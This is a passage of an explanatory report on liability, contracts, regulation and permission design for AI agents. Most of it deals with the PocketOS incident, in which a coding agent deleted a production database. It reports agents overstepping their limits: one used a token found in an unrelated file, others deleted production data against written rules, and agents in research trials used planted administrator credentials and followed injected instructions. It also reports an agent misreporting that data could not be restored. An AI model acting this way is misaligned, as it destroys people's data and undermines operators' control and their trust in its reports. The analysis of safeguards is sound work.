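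Ferguson is right that an agent's unexpected behaviour should not excuse the company that ran it. His account of the facts is less convincing, because telling an agent to do a task does not mean telling it to use every method it finds. Dickinson Wright quotes OpenAI as attributing the Hugging Face attack to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". OpenAI has an interest in that account, but Meta's forum agent also went beyond its task when it posted its answer. Unlike a hammer, an agent can choose a method that its user did not. The company can still be liable for that choice, just as an employer can be liable for a careless employee.

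The comparison also does not settle who wields the hammer when one company builds an agent and another uses it. OpenAI did both in the Hugging Face case. If a hospital runs a vendor's agent, the hospital looks more like the person holding the hammer and the vendor more like its manufacturer. Ferguson's record suggests he is somewhat reluctant to pursue manufacturers. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC* that Ferguson dissented in 2024 from an FTC order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake reviews, because he thought the agency was penalising a developer for what others might do with its tool. The FTC cancelled the order at the end of 2025, after Ferguson had become chairman.

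He wants the FTC to use its existing powers rather than seek new ones, but his remarks are not a ruling. He raised the possibility of extending to AI developers the authority the agency has over companies that fail to disclose data breaches. In October the agency issued subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. A subpoena demands information and does not mean that a company broke the law.

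Zweifel-Keegan thinks Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails will in practice require companies to keep logs of who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. This is an inference from a speech, though a sensible one.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

US hacking law is hard to apply to agents because it depends on what a person intended. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that such laws are not well equipped to extend liability to agents. A company that tells an agent to finish a difficult test may not intend it to break into a computer, and may not know if it does.

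On 1 October the senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill to close this gap, the AI Agent Accountability Act. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes its main provisions:

- hacking law would cover operators that knowingly run an agent which recklessly causes damage or loss;
- developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place;
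- the US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to block operators and developers from committing or attempting hacking offences.

MeriTalk's headline is misleading because the bill would make people and companies liable, not agents. Its summary of the operator's offence also applies the word "recklessly" to the agent, so a court would have to decide whether software can be reckless. Hawley has explained the idea more clearly by attributing the recklessness to users, who can be guilty of it. He wrote that users should be liable when they "deploy the agents in a reckless way", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

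Proving recklessness could still be hard. It would be easy against an operator that gave an agent administrator's rights and ignored warnings. A clinic that bought a well-reviewed product and followed the instructions would probably not have been reckless, even if the agent broke into a laboratory's database. METR's president, Chris Painter, told the September hearing that agents often work too fast for detailed human supervision (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). If that is true of everyone's agents, a defendant could argue that supervising them loosely is normal. A prosecutor could reply that people should not run agents they cannot supervise.

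The bill was still pending on 9 November, when Dickinson Wright published its analysis. If the current Congress does not pass it, it will lapse in early January 2027 and the sponsors will have to introduce it again. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects the new Democratic majorities to press for AI legislation but considers its scope and timing uncertain under divided government. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has objected to anything that might hinder the industry.

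The bill covers hacking, so even if it passes, it would not help someone like Moffatt, or a lecturer whose university's agent wrongly refuses her expenses.

| Legal route in North America | Who would answer | Main difficulty for the injured person |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent misrepresentation | The company whose chatbot gave the information | Showing a lack of reasonable care |
| Contract made by an electronic agent | The person or company using the agent | A dispute over what the agent agreed to |
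| Product liability | The company that made or sold the product | Showing a defect, and that the software counts as a product |
| Current federal hacking law | Whoever intentionally gained access | Proving intent |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators and developers | Proving recklessness or missing safeguards, if the bill passes |

Other plaintiffs have gone to court without waiting for Congress. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit, has sued OpenAI under California's computer-access and unfair-competition laws. Florida's attorney general has sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a case that could test whether an executive can be held personally liable for a company's AI products.

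### Contracts that make the customer responsible

Senators want to hold developers liable, but many providers' contracts put the risk on their customers. Meta's updated Commercial Terms took effect on 30 October 2026 and cover businesses that use its pages, advertising accounts or WhatsApp Business. The terms make the customer "solely responsible" for AI features and the resulting content, and warn that the features may make mistakes, according to National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms*. A business accepts the terms by continuing to use the products. Separate terms for Meta's AI agents for businesses require the customer to indemnify Meta, or cover its costs, if someone brings a claim over the customer's use of the agent.

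Suppose a shoe shop uses one of these agents to answer customers on WhatsApp. The shop accepts returns for 30 days, but the agent tells 100 customers that they have 60, and each returns an $80 pair after the 30 days are up. A tribunal that followed Rivers would hold the shop to the agent's answer, so the shop would have to refund $8,000. Meta's terms exclude its liability for lost revenue as far as the law allows. If a customer also sued Meta, the shop might have to pay Meta's legal fees.

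The customers never signed that contract, so it does not prevent them from suing Meta, and it does not bind a regulator. It only determines whether Meta or the shop ultimately bears the cost. The contract therefore cannot make the shop "solely responsible" to everyone, but it may leave a small business with the whole loss.

Other providers use similar language. Anthropic's consumer terms make the user responsible for all "Actions", including operating software and other systems on the user's behalf. Its terms for schools make the customer responsible for all activity under its account. The *AI Credits Terms of Service* (2026) of Sanity, a much smaller software company, make subscribers solely responsible for anything they do in reliance on AI output. In November OpenAI revised the terms of its new ChatGPT Business Hub after lawyers questioned a broad waiver of legal claims. The new version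 still releases claims that arise from a company's own "Business Agent", according to Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns*.

Providers have a reasonable argument for some of this. Anthropic does not know what access a school has given an agent, and it could not price its service sensibly if it had to insure every use. The deployer also decides whether a person reviews the output, though a provider can require that review. Anthropic's usage policy of 12 November 2026 requires human oversight of high-impact decisions about people, according to Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026). A deployer that leaves such decisions to an agent might therefore breach its provider's rules as well as being liable to the person affected.

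But the shoe shop cannot inspect or retrain Meta's model, and Meta may change it without asking. Under the American Medical Association's criteria for accountability, Meta would bear much of this loss. A hospital system may be able to negotiate terms like these, but a shop that needs a WhatsApp account cannot.

### Reporting incidents

People can only hold a deployer responsible if they find out what happened. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, but someone whose record an agent has altered or disclosed may not know until the organisation tells them. An organisation that expects to pay compensation has a reason to delay telling them.

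Disclosure rules depend more on the type of harm than on whether AI caused it. Health-privacy law governed the Ontario hospital's breach, for example. A listed US company must report a cybersecurity incident to investors within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important enough to matter to them. A slow investigation can therefore delay the report considerably.

In May 2026, Community Bank had to file a disclosure after the use of an AI application it had never approved. This was apparently a more ordinary case of shadow AI than the Ontario one. A rule that covered only approved tools would miss the cases in which an organisation has the least control.

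Disclosure often takes much longer than four days. In Manifold's ledger of 59 incidents, the median time to disclosure is 70 days. A company that deletes its logs every 30 days would by then have nothing left from the day of the incident. The true median is probably longer, because the ledger cannot include incidents that nobody has disclosed. Information Age reported in November 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached the Australian government's Medicare data portal in June and that the government learned of it only in September.

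Painter asked senators for more public reporting of unwanted agent behaviour, and several agreed, according to Krishnan. Public reports would let other deployers check whether their own agents have the same permissions. They would also give plaintiffs evidence, which may explain why some companies are reluctant to report.

### Deployers' duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives deployers duties separate from those of providers. A contract with the provider can divide the cost of a failure, but it cannot cancel these duties. Most of them apply only to "high-risk" systems, a category that includes software for recruiting or dismissing workers, deciding on university admissions and assessing eligibility for public benefits. If a shop in Paris used an agent that recommended dismissing an employee, as Luna did in San Francisco, the agent would probably count as high-risk.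 An agent that books meetings or answers questions about shoes normally would not.

Article 26 of the Act requires the deployer of a high-risk system to:

- follow the provider's instructions for use;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
- make sure that input data under its control are relevant and representative;
- monitor the system, and suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities if it may present a serious risk;
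- report serious incidents promptly, first to the provider and then to the authorities;
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months;
- tell workers before using the system in their workplace, and tell people when it makes or assists decisions about them.

Public bodies and some private deployers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use such a system.

The requirement that overseers have authority could make a practical difference, because a finance manager who can reopen a claim would meet it but a clerk who may only click "approve" would not. The six-month rule would also preserve evidence in many of the incidents that take ten weeks to emerge.

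These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A hospital or university in the EU could run a high-risk agent for another year before Article 26 applies, although data protection and employment law already apply.

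A narrower set of transparency duties kept the August 2026 date. For example, a deployer that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI produced it. The duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The rule could therefore cover an agent that posts notices on a public website without approval, but would not cover a drafting aid whose text an editor checks.

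## PocketOS and the design of agent permissions and registers

Permissions limit what an agent can damage, while the law mostly determines who pays afterwards. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. A production database is the live one that customers depend on, and the agent was supposed to be working in the staging environment, a separate area for testing changes. The next day, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published an angry account on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

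The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task it came across a credential that did not match, and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It used a token it found in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway also accepted it for other operations, including deletion. The agent deleted the volume with a single command, which took nine seconds by Crane's account. The command also deleted Railway's backups of the volume, and the most recent copy PocketOS could restore was three months old.

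On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway recovered the missing data by Sunday.

### What the founder and the companies said

Crane blames Cursor and Railway. Cursor advertises guardrails against destructive commands, and PocketOS had added its own safety rules, but neither stopped the agent. Railway let one request delete a live volume without confirmation and kept the backups in the same volume. Crane says less about PocketOS, which had left the token where the agent could read it and had no recent copy of its data elsewhere. He writes that he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do. Railway's documentation did warn that wiping a volume deletes its backups.

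*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab, gives the company's account. He explains that the request was properly authenticated, so Railway's system carried it out as it would a request from any other program. Customers who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the older route the agent used had no such delay. Railway offered narrower tokens than the account-wide one PocketOS had, though Abdelwahab concedes that the company had not made the choice obvious. He also writes that Railway had kept separate disaster backups offsite, and that the ordinary backups only looked unavailable.

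Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the tokens, and both are partly right. Crane claimed that customers could not limit a token by operation, environment or resource, but Railway offers project tokens that reach only one environment in one project. Its documentation from August 2026 still distinguishes these tokens by what they can reach, not by which operations they allow. A company's web domains usually belong to its live service, so even if PocketOS had chosen a project token for its production domains, the agent could probably still have used it to delete the production volume.

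Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said his team restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane, according to *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, an ABC News article (Leib, 2026). Crane had already given the same figure and praised Cooper. But the 30 minutes do not include the earlier wait, which was what mattered at the rental desks. Crane had first contacted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, and more than 30 hours later Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible.

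Cooper called the agent a "rogue customer AI". "Rogue" fits better here than it did at Meta, because this agent was subject to written rules against destructive commands. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but its article includes no reply from either. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken its rules. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model generates such text in response to the question. The rule it quoted was about git, a tool for managing code, and did not mention storage volumes.

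### Which controls would have prevented the loss

Giving each agent its own identity is usually the first step in designing permissions, but it restricts an agent only if the agent cannot use someone else's credentials. PocketOS could have given the agent an account that worked only in staging, but that alone would not have saved the database. The agent would still have found the domain token, and Railway would have accepted it as a valid PocketOS credential.

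Limiting the token to certain actions, such as changing domains, would have prevented this deletion because Railway would have refused the request. DigitalOcean (2024), another hosting company, had introduced tokens limited to particular actions, such as updating a firewall, two years earlier. Limiting the token to certain resources would also have worked if the production volume was not among them, as would a time limit if the token had expired before that Friday. Railway's tokens for apps that a user authorises through a consent screen last an hour, but the agent found a long-lived token.

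The next step is to link the agent to the person who delegated the task, so that a service can compare the request with that person's authority. Snowflake, which hosts business data, describes a working example in *Restricted Session Scope for agents (General availability)* (2026). An administrator limits what agents may do on a user's behalf, and an agent gets only the permissions allowed by both that limit and the user's own roles. A developer who may delete tables could therefore use an agent that may only read them. A similar limit at Railway could have blocked the deletion, but only if Railway recognised that an agent was making the request, and a token copied from a file does not show who is using it.

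Requiring approval for irreversible acts would probably have prevented the loss too, but Railway was better placed than Cursor to ask for it, because Railway knew exactly which operation it was about to perform. The agent sent its request as a shell command, a line of text for the computer to run, so Cursor had no tool labelled "delete volume" to watch for. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), which reviews nine incidents, finds that when an agent deletes something through a shell, an approval rule may detect only that it used the shell.

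Crane wants services to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete itself. One of his suggestions is typing the volume's name, but an agent could easily do that, so a message to a person's phone would be safer. The message would also have to describe the volume clearly, because a developer who thinks the agent is tidying up staging may well approve deleting "volume 3d2c42fb" but would probably not approve deleting "production volume, in use now".

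An AI agent can lose an instruction to ask before acting. An OpenClaw agent deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, a safety director at Meta, who thought it had lost her instruction when it summarised their conversation.

Revoking the token once the agent had started would have been too slow, since nobody can cancel a token within nine seconds of an unexpected command. But if PocketOS had deleted the token after setting up its domains, it would no longer have worked when the agent found it.

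A log that the agent could not edit would have given Crane better evidence than the confession, though it would not have prevented the deletion. *ACAP* (2026), an individual's IETF draft for a new kind of credential, proposes a log in which each entry includes a fingerprint computed from the entry before it. If someone alters an old entry, it no longer matches the fingerprint in the next one. The log covers the life of the credential, so an investigator would still need Railway's record of what the agent deleted.

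A week after the incident, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that deletions through the older route could now also be undone for 48 hours. Abdelwahab adds that the company now delays deleting the backups too. These changes would have reduced PocketOS's loss to a short interruption. Crane noticed the deletion at once, but the agent acted on a Friday afternoon, so a company that closes for the weekend might not have found out before the 48 hours ended on Sunday afternoon.

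The underlying permissions have changed less. After the incident Cooper promoted a product called Guardrails, but the three policies in Railway's *Guardrails* concern web addresses, network connections and the sources of new code, not deletion. In August a customer, dimau, asked on Railway's forum for a token that would let an agent read but not change anything (*Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*). The accepted answer, apparently from another user, was that Railway has no such token. The respondent suggested Railway's connector for agents and written instructions to ask first, although written instructions had already failed at PocketOS.

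### Testing least privilege on databases

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) compares PocketOS with two earlier incidents. In July 2025 an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a production database during a declared freeze on changes, then wrongly told the user the data could not be restored. In February 2026 another agent deleted the database of DataTalks.Club along with its automatic backups, and Amazon recovered the data a day later from an internal copy. In all three cases, instructions failed to stop the agent, and the data survived because somebody had a copy the agent could not reach.

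The researchers, who develop a database tool, then tested what limits the damage. They used scripts, without any AI, to make 22 typical mistakes on four database systems. The minimum backups that the vendors recommend were enough to recover every tracked record that was lost. The researchers also ran 9,468 trials on nine systems in which agents built on small open-weight models did tasks such as freeing up disk space. With the standard settings and no extra backups, permanent losses occurred in none of the 432 trials on Cassandra, which takes a snapshot before it drops or empties a table, and in 15% of trials on MySQL and SQLite, the highest share. In more than half of the trials with a loss, though, the agent had deleted only a spare copy of the orders table.

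Least privilege gave mixed results. It stopped agents from dropping whole tables on most systems, but still let them delete individual records because the application needed that permission. It prevented all loss of original records on two systems but made almost no difference on four others, partly because some agents followed an instruction hidden in the data and deleted records they were allowed to delete.

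The researchers had also planted an administrator's credential in one of the tables. Agents used it in only 24 of 4,032 trials with restricted permissions, but most agents never saw it. Qwen3.5-9B saw it in 70 trials and used it in 20, while another model saw it in 34 and used it in four. Most of these uses followed a refused request, which resembles what happened at PocketOS. These models are much weaker than Opus 4.6, so the rates may not apply to it. But the results suggest that restricting an agent's own account is not enough if the agent can find a stronger credential.

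The agents' reports were also unreliable. Kaya and colleagues found that at least a fifth of the damaging trials ended without a usable report, usually because the agent ran out of steps before writing one. A company that learned of mistakes only from its agents would miss many of them.

### Authority to trade up to $50,000

A delegation record puts these controls in one place. It states what an agent may do, for whom and until when, in a form that another organisation's software can check. Suppose Elena Ruiz, the treasurer of a US company that buys parts in Europe, lets an agent buy and sell euros within a $50,000 limit during March.

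| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Treasury agent 4, with its own credential |
| Delegated by | Elena Ruiz, treasurer, whose own limit is $200,000 |
| Permitted action | Buy and sell euros through one named broker |
| Amount | Euros that cost no more than $50,000 at any time |
| Loss limit | Stop trading after losing $2,000 |
| Period | 9 a.m. on 1 March to 5 p.m. on 31 March |
| Needs Ruiz's approval | Any other currency, any withdrawal |
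| Passing authority to other agents | Not allowed |
| Who can revoke it | Ruiz, her deputy or the broker |
| Log | Kept by the broker, where the agent cannot edit it |

The amount needs careful wording, because "up to $50,000" could mean the total the agent may buy during the month or the most it may hold at once. If the agent buys $50,000 of euros, sells them for $49,500 and does this 20 times, it loses $10,000. A limit on total purchases would block the second purchase, but a limit on holdings would allow all 20, which add up to $1 million. The record therefore also has a loss limit, which would end the trading after four rounds.

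The broker has to check the record itself before each trade, so that revoking the agent's authority stops the next one. If Ruiz revokes that authority at 10 a.m. and the agent holds a token valid until 10:50, a broker that checks only the token will accept trades for another 50 minutes. Similarly, tokens Railway has issued to apps can work for up to an hour after the user withdraws access.

Delinea, a company that sells access controls, reported in 2026 that 99.7% of the organisations it surveyed had access policies, while about 51% checked them in real time. Delinea benefits from making that gap look alarming, and a figure as high as 99.7% may include some very loose policies. A real-time check also can't stop a harmful action that the permission allows, and Railway's check at the moment of the PocketOS deletion found a valid token.

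Software from different companies would need a common format for such records. *AAP for OAuth 2.0* (2026), another individual's draft submitted to the IETF, has fields for the agent, the operator it works for, the permitted action and its limits, and the human oversight required. The IETF develops internet standards, but anyone can submit a draft, and neither this one nor the credential proposal is a standard.

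Checking the limits should be plain arithmetic. In *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) propose combining fixed rules with a language model that judges unclear cases. In their illustrative example, a model decides whether an email agent's draft has reached the point where a person must approve it. They have not evaluated the framework. A model might help to identify an unusual trade, but the broker should not rely on one to check whether a $51,000 trade exceeds a $50,000 limit.

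### Proposals for profiles and registers

The most detailed of the institutional proposals is the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP), which is unrelated to the credential draft with the same initials. It comes from the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook written with the consultancy Capgemini. An organisation fills in one profile for each use of an agent. The seven sections cover:

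- the agent's identity and purpose;
- the workflow, systems and data involved;
- what the agent may do, and which acts need approval;
- the technical controls that enforce those limits;
- the test results required before release or before the agent gets more authority;
- monitoring, incidents and changes;
- who signed off, and when they must review the decision.

A profile might have helped PocketOS because the playbook requires a technical control behind every limit. If PocketOS had written "may not delete production data", someone would have had to find the control that enforced this, and might have discovered that Railway had no token that allowed domain changes but forbade deletion. PocketOS could then have moved the token out of the agent's reach or kept a backup elsewhere. But this would have worked only if someone had remembered the token, because the forgotten file would not have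 appeared on a list of systems the agent was supposed to use.

Under the playbook, when one agent gives work to another, the second may do only what both agents' profiles allow, so an agent cannot pass on authority it lacks. This rule limits the types of action agents can take but not necessarily their total amount. If Ruiz let her agent use helpers, the broker would have to count all the agents' actions together against one $50,000 limit.

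An organisation could combine its profiles into a register similar to the one UT Austin's chief information officer has suggested. In *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority*, an article for the World Economic Forum, Duet says the profile treats agents as organisational actors rather than software tools. The playbook is more cautious and calls its comparison with a new employee only "structural", because agents have no clear legal status or moral responsibility.

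A different kind of register would be open to outsiders and work like a power of attorney, a document in which one person authorises another to act for them. A bank given this document can read what it permits and refuse anything else. Similarly, Ruiz's broker could look up the agent in the register, find the $50,000 limit and see whether she had revoked the agent's authority. This could also reduce disputes over apparent authority, because a broker that accepted an $80,000 trade would find it hard to argue that it had reasonably believed the agent could make it.

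Software cannot agree to act for anyone, so the entry would record what Ruiz's company had agreed to answer for. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues for a named person behind every consequential decision, including the standing instructions that agents carry out. It also argues that the record should show who challenged the decision beforehand and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. If Ruiz leaves the company, her successor could at least learn from her name on the entry that the instruction exists, but the company would still have to assign the entry to the successor.

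A register also needs a way to verify that the right agent is using an entry. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, propose an identity that combines a fingerprint of the model, a record of its behaviour, a cryptographic key and a delegation from a human. The delegation expires, and the system should block an agent that exceeds its budget or deadline. They designed this for open networks in which the parties share no trusted intermediary. Ruiz's company already has a contract with its broker, so a simpler arrangement would probably be enough.

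In the United States, NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative is meant to encourage common standards for agents, and the agency's work on agent identity, including the draft by Booth and colleagues, is unfinished. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI Verify Foundation published the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in 2026. Like the playbook's, its expectations vary with where an agent works, and it focuses particularly on settings where no single party controls identity, authorisation and oversight, as the World Economic Forum notes.

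| Proposal | What it asks for | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum's profile | A signed record for each use of an agent, with controls, tests and reviews | Organisations that choose to adopt it |
| Register modelled on power of attorney | An entry that outsiders can check before dealing with an agent | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it |
| NIST's initiative | Work towards common standards, including for identity | Nobody directly; companies may adopt the results |
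| Singapore's framework | Oversight and controls suited to the agent's setting | Nobody directly; it is guidance, though existing law still applies |

None of these would have obliged PocketOS or Railway to do anything in April, but a contract or an insurance policy could have. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) analyses the deletion as an insurable loss that includes PocketOS's own data and revenue and, depending on its customers' contracts, possible claims from them. It attributes the failure to both the token's broad permissions and backups being stored with the live data. An insurer that asked about both before selling a policy might change a small company's behaviour sooner than a voluntary framework would.

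### Delays, stale lists and permitted mistakes

Approval takes time, so some people turn it off. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers on one team who let their coding agents run commands without asking, because constant confirmations interrupted their work. The agents could also reach credentials for production databases, and two of the agents deleted tables in production. Both were temporary tables that the developers had recently created and planned to rebuild, so the company lost no production data and did not treat the deletions as security incidents. This anonymous anecdote does not show how common the practice is, but it shows why a company might not notice the danger until an agent deletes an important table.

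Requiring approval for fewer commands saves time and makes developers more likely to read each request. If an agent runs 200 commands a day and a developer spends 15 seconds on each approval, the approvals take 50 minutes. If only two of those commands could destroy something, approving just those two takes half a minute. Picking out the two is difficult, but it is easier for the service that carries out the command than for the software that sends it. The World Economic Forum also suggests rotating the people who approve requests and testing them with cases where the right answer is known. Separation of duties adds further delay because a second person has to be available.

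Registers go out of date as agents get new tools, models and owners. If a company has 200 agents, each changes twice a year and staff forget to record one change in ten, the register gains 40 errors a year. The playbook calls for a fresh review whenever an agent's tools or authority change, but someone has to notice the change first. A company can also restrict staff access without restricting its existing credentials. Railway's *Access groups* explains how to limit which projects staff see, but warns that this does not affect tokens already issued, so a token like the one at PocketOS could keep its access.

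A stale entry can be worse than a missing one if outsiders rely on it. A broker that finds no entry for an agent will probably call the company, but a broker that finds Ruiz's name and a valid date may accept the trade months after she has left.

Even a current and accurate record determines only whether an act is allowed. The draft format for delegation records explicitly excludes whether an agent's decisions are correct. For example, Ruiz's agent could buy $50,000 of euros in a week when the company has no European bills to pay. The broker would carry out the trade because it was within every limit, and Ruiz would have to read the log to discover the mistake.

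## Why access accumulates, and whether it makes an agent an institutional actor

PocketOS's coding agent could delete production data because of a token somebody had created for another purpose, though the company never decided to give it that power. In several of the other cases, too, an agent's access came from separate decisions that nobody had considered together. There are five plausible explanations for why access accumulates, though the evidence for them is uneven. Much of the evidence comes from programming, which accounts for nearly half of what agents do through Anthropic's public interface for developers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

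### How an agent's access grows

An agent that works through a person's account starts with all of that person's access, including access the person has not used for years. Most of the health organisations in Imprivata's survey used this arrangement at least in part. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes a case at Amazon in December 2025. The company's coding agent, Kiro, had to fix a defect in a service that shows customers their cloud costs. It deleted the production environment to rebuild it, which caused a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon blamed "user error", because the engineer's permissions had been broader than they should have been. Amazon also required two people to approve such work, but it had written this rule for human engineers and never extended it to agents, so Kiro had the engineer's access without that check. Inheriting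 a person's access explains why an agent's access is broad from the first day, but not why it keeps growing.

An agent's access grows partly through connectors. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* says the most direct way for users to stay in control is to decide what Claude can do, for example by choosing which tools to enable. That works well for one tool, but the risk often comes from a combination. An office might let its agent read the mailbox in March and browse the web in May. Each request is reasonable, but together they complete Willison's lethal trifecta, the three capabilities that an attacker needs to steal data. A tenth connector creates nine new pairs, and a reviewer who assesses only that connector misses them all. Meta's researchers showed that combined tools can turn a harmless request into a harmful result, but they did not study how organisations approve connectors, so this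 explanation relies more on logic than on data.

Vendors can also change a product that customers already use. Epic and Oracle added ordering and billing to software that began by writing notes. A better documented example is Claude Code, which used to ask users by default before it ran commands. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that from 14 August, new sessions on its individual and team plans would replace most of these requests with an automated check. In October Anthropic said it would extend the new default to most Claude apps. Customers could switch it off, and those who had already set their own default kept that setting.

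After the product update, the agent could reach the same files as before but needed fewer approvals. An institutional actor is one that acts without approval of each step, so a company's agent could become one through an update that nobody at the company chose. Anthropic defends the update by arguing that the automated check catches more dangerous commands than users do. The check also sets aside users' broadest standing permissions, so the update reduced the agent's freedom in that respect.

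The best evidence concerns users who approve less carefully as they gain experience. The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's February 2026 analysis of millions of interactions, new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it for roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but an interruption would have come too late at PocketOS. People who distrusted the tool may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session, which would explain part of the difference.

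Anthropic published figures in August that point more clearly to fatigue. Users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans it showed them. In its test with paid developers, about 17% refused a dangerous command early in a session, and about 5% did after 50 or more requests. Growing trust could explain some of a change over 750 sessions, but it explains a fall within one session less well. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic was promoting an alternative to manual approval when it published these data.

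Two university surveys support the same conclusion. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that 33.6% of the software practitioners who answered its questions about permissions had become less careful with requests over time. That is probably an underestimate, because people were reporting their own carelessness. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than others. This may be because they use agents more, but the finding gives little reason to expect warnings alone to help.

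A careless approval lets one command through, but it becomes lasting access when the user clicks "always allow". This option reduces fatigue but can "silently widen the trusted surface", according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let it run certain commands without asking, and Anthropic reports that the share was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems. User review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. Because the paper examined only reports of problems, these figures do not show how often automatic approval goes well.

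The evidence that nobody reviews an agent's total access is mostly circumstantial, such as the Ontario hospital's forgotten invitation. The standing rules in Claude Code are stronger evidence. Many let the agent run any Python program, which allows it to do almost anything, including deleting files or sending them elsewhere, even though the permission sounds limited. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) recommends auditing an agent's actions over a long period, because each increase in its authority may look reasonable by itself. An auditor would ask whether the agent's reach is growing and whether the organisation can still reconstruct and undo what it does.

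Hospital clerks and registrars rarely write rules for shell commands, so inherited accounts and vendors' additions probably matter more in their offices than the programming data suggest. Missing reviews let access from the other four sources accumulate, though they don't give an agent any access themselves.

### Rule debt and the power to execute

Access alone is a weak reason to call software an institutional actor. The case is stronger if the agent also takes over decisions that the organisation used to make through its own systems. Organisations build much of their policy into ordinary software. Approval workflows enforce spending rules, permission systems determine who may change a record, and audit logs preserve the evidence.

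Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, argue that agents create rule debt, the "latent governance burden" that an organisation builds up when its decision rules "migrate from formal information systems into ungoverned agentic execution environments", such as informal prompts. The organisation must eventually list these rules, track their versions, test them and reconcile them with its official policy.

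The $180 limit on the lecturer's hotel claim is a setting in the university's expense system that the finance office can look up. If somebody adds "be generous about cancelled flights" to the reimbursement agent's instructions, that sentence also affects who gets paid, but it has no owner or version history, and nobody has tested how the agent will interpret "generous". If the agent pays 300 such claims a year at an average of $60 over the limit, the university spends an extra $18,000 a year under a policy it never adopted.

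Rule debt is a theoretical idea that Hydari and Muzaffar support with illustrations, not field data. Human clerks also apply unwritten rules, whereas an instruction to an agent is at least written down. A university could avoid much of the debt by making someone responsible for the instructions and testing every change. The instructions would still not capture the whole rule, because an agent can handle the same claim differently on another run or after the vendor replaces the model.

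Dong (2026), in *When Execution Is No Longer Human*, looks at the same change in terms of power, starting from a distinction that the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole analysed in 1997. Formal authority is the recognised right to decide, while execution power is the practical ability to make things happen. A manager may be formally in charge of a process that only one engineer knows how to run. An agent has execution power but no formal authority, since it holds no office or place in the hierarchy.

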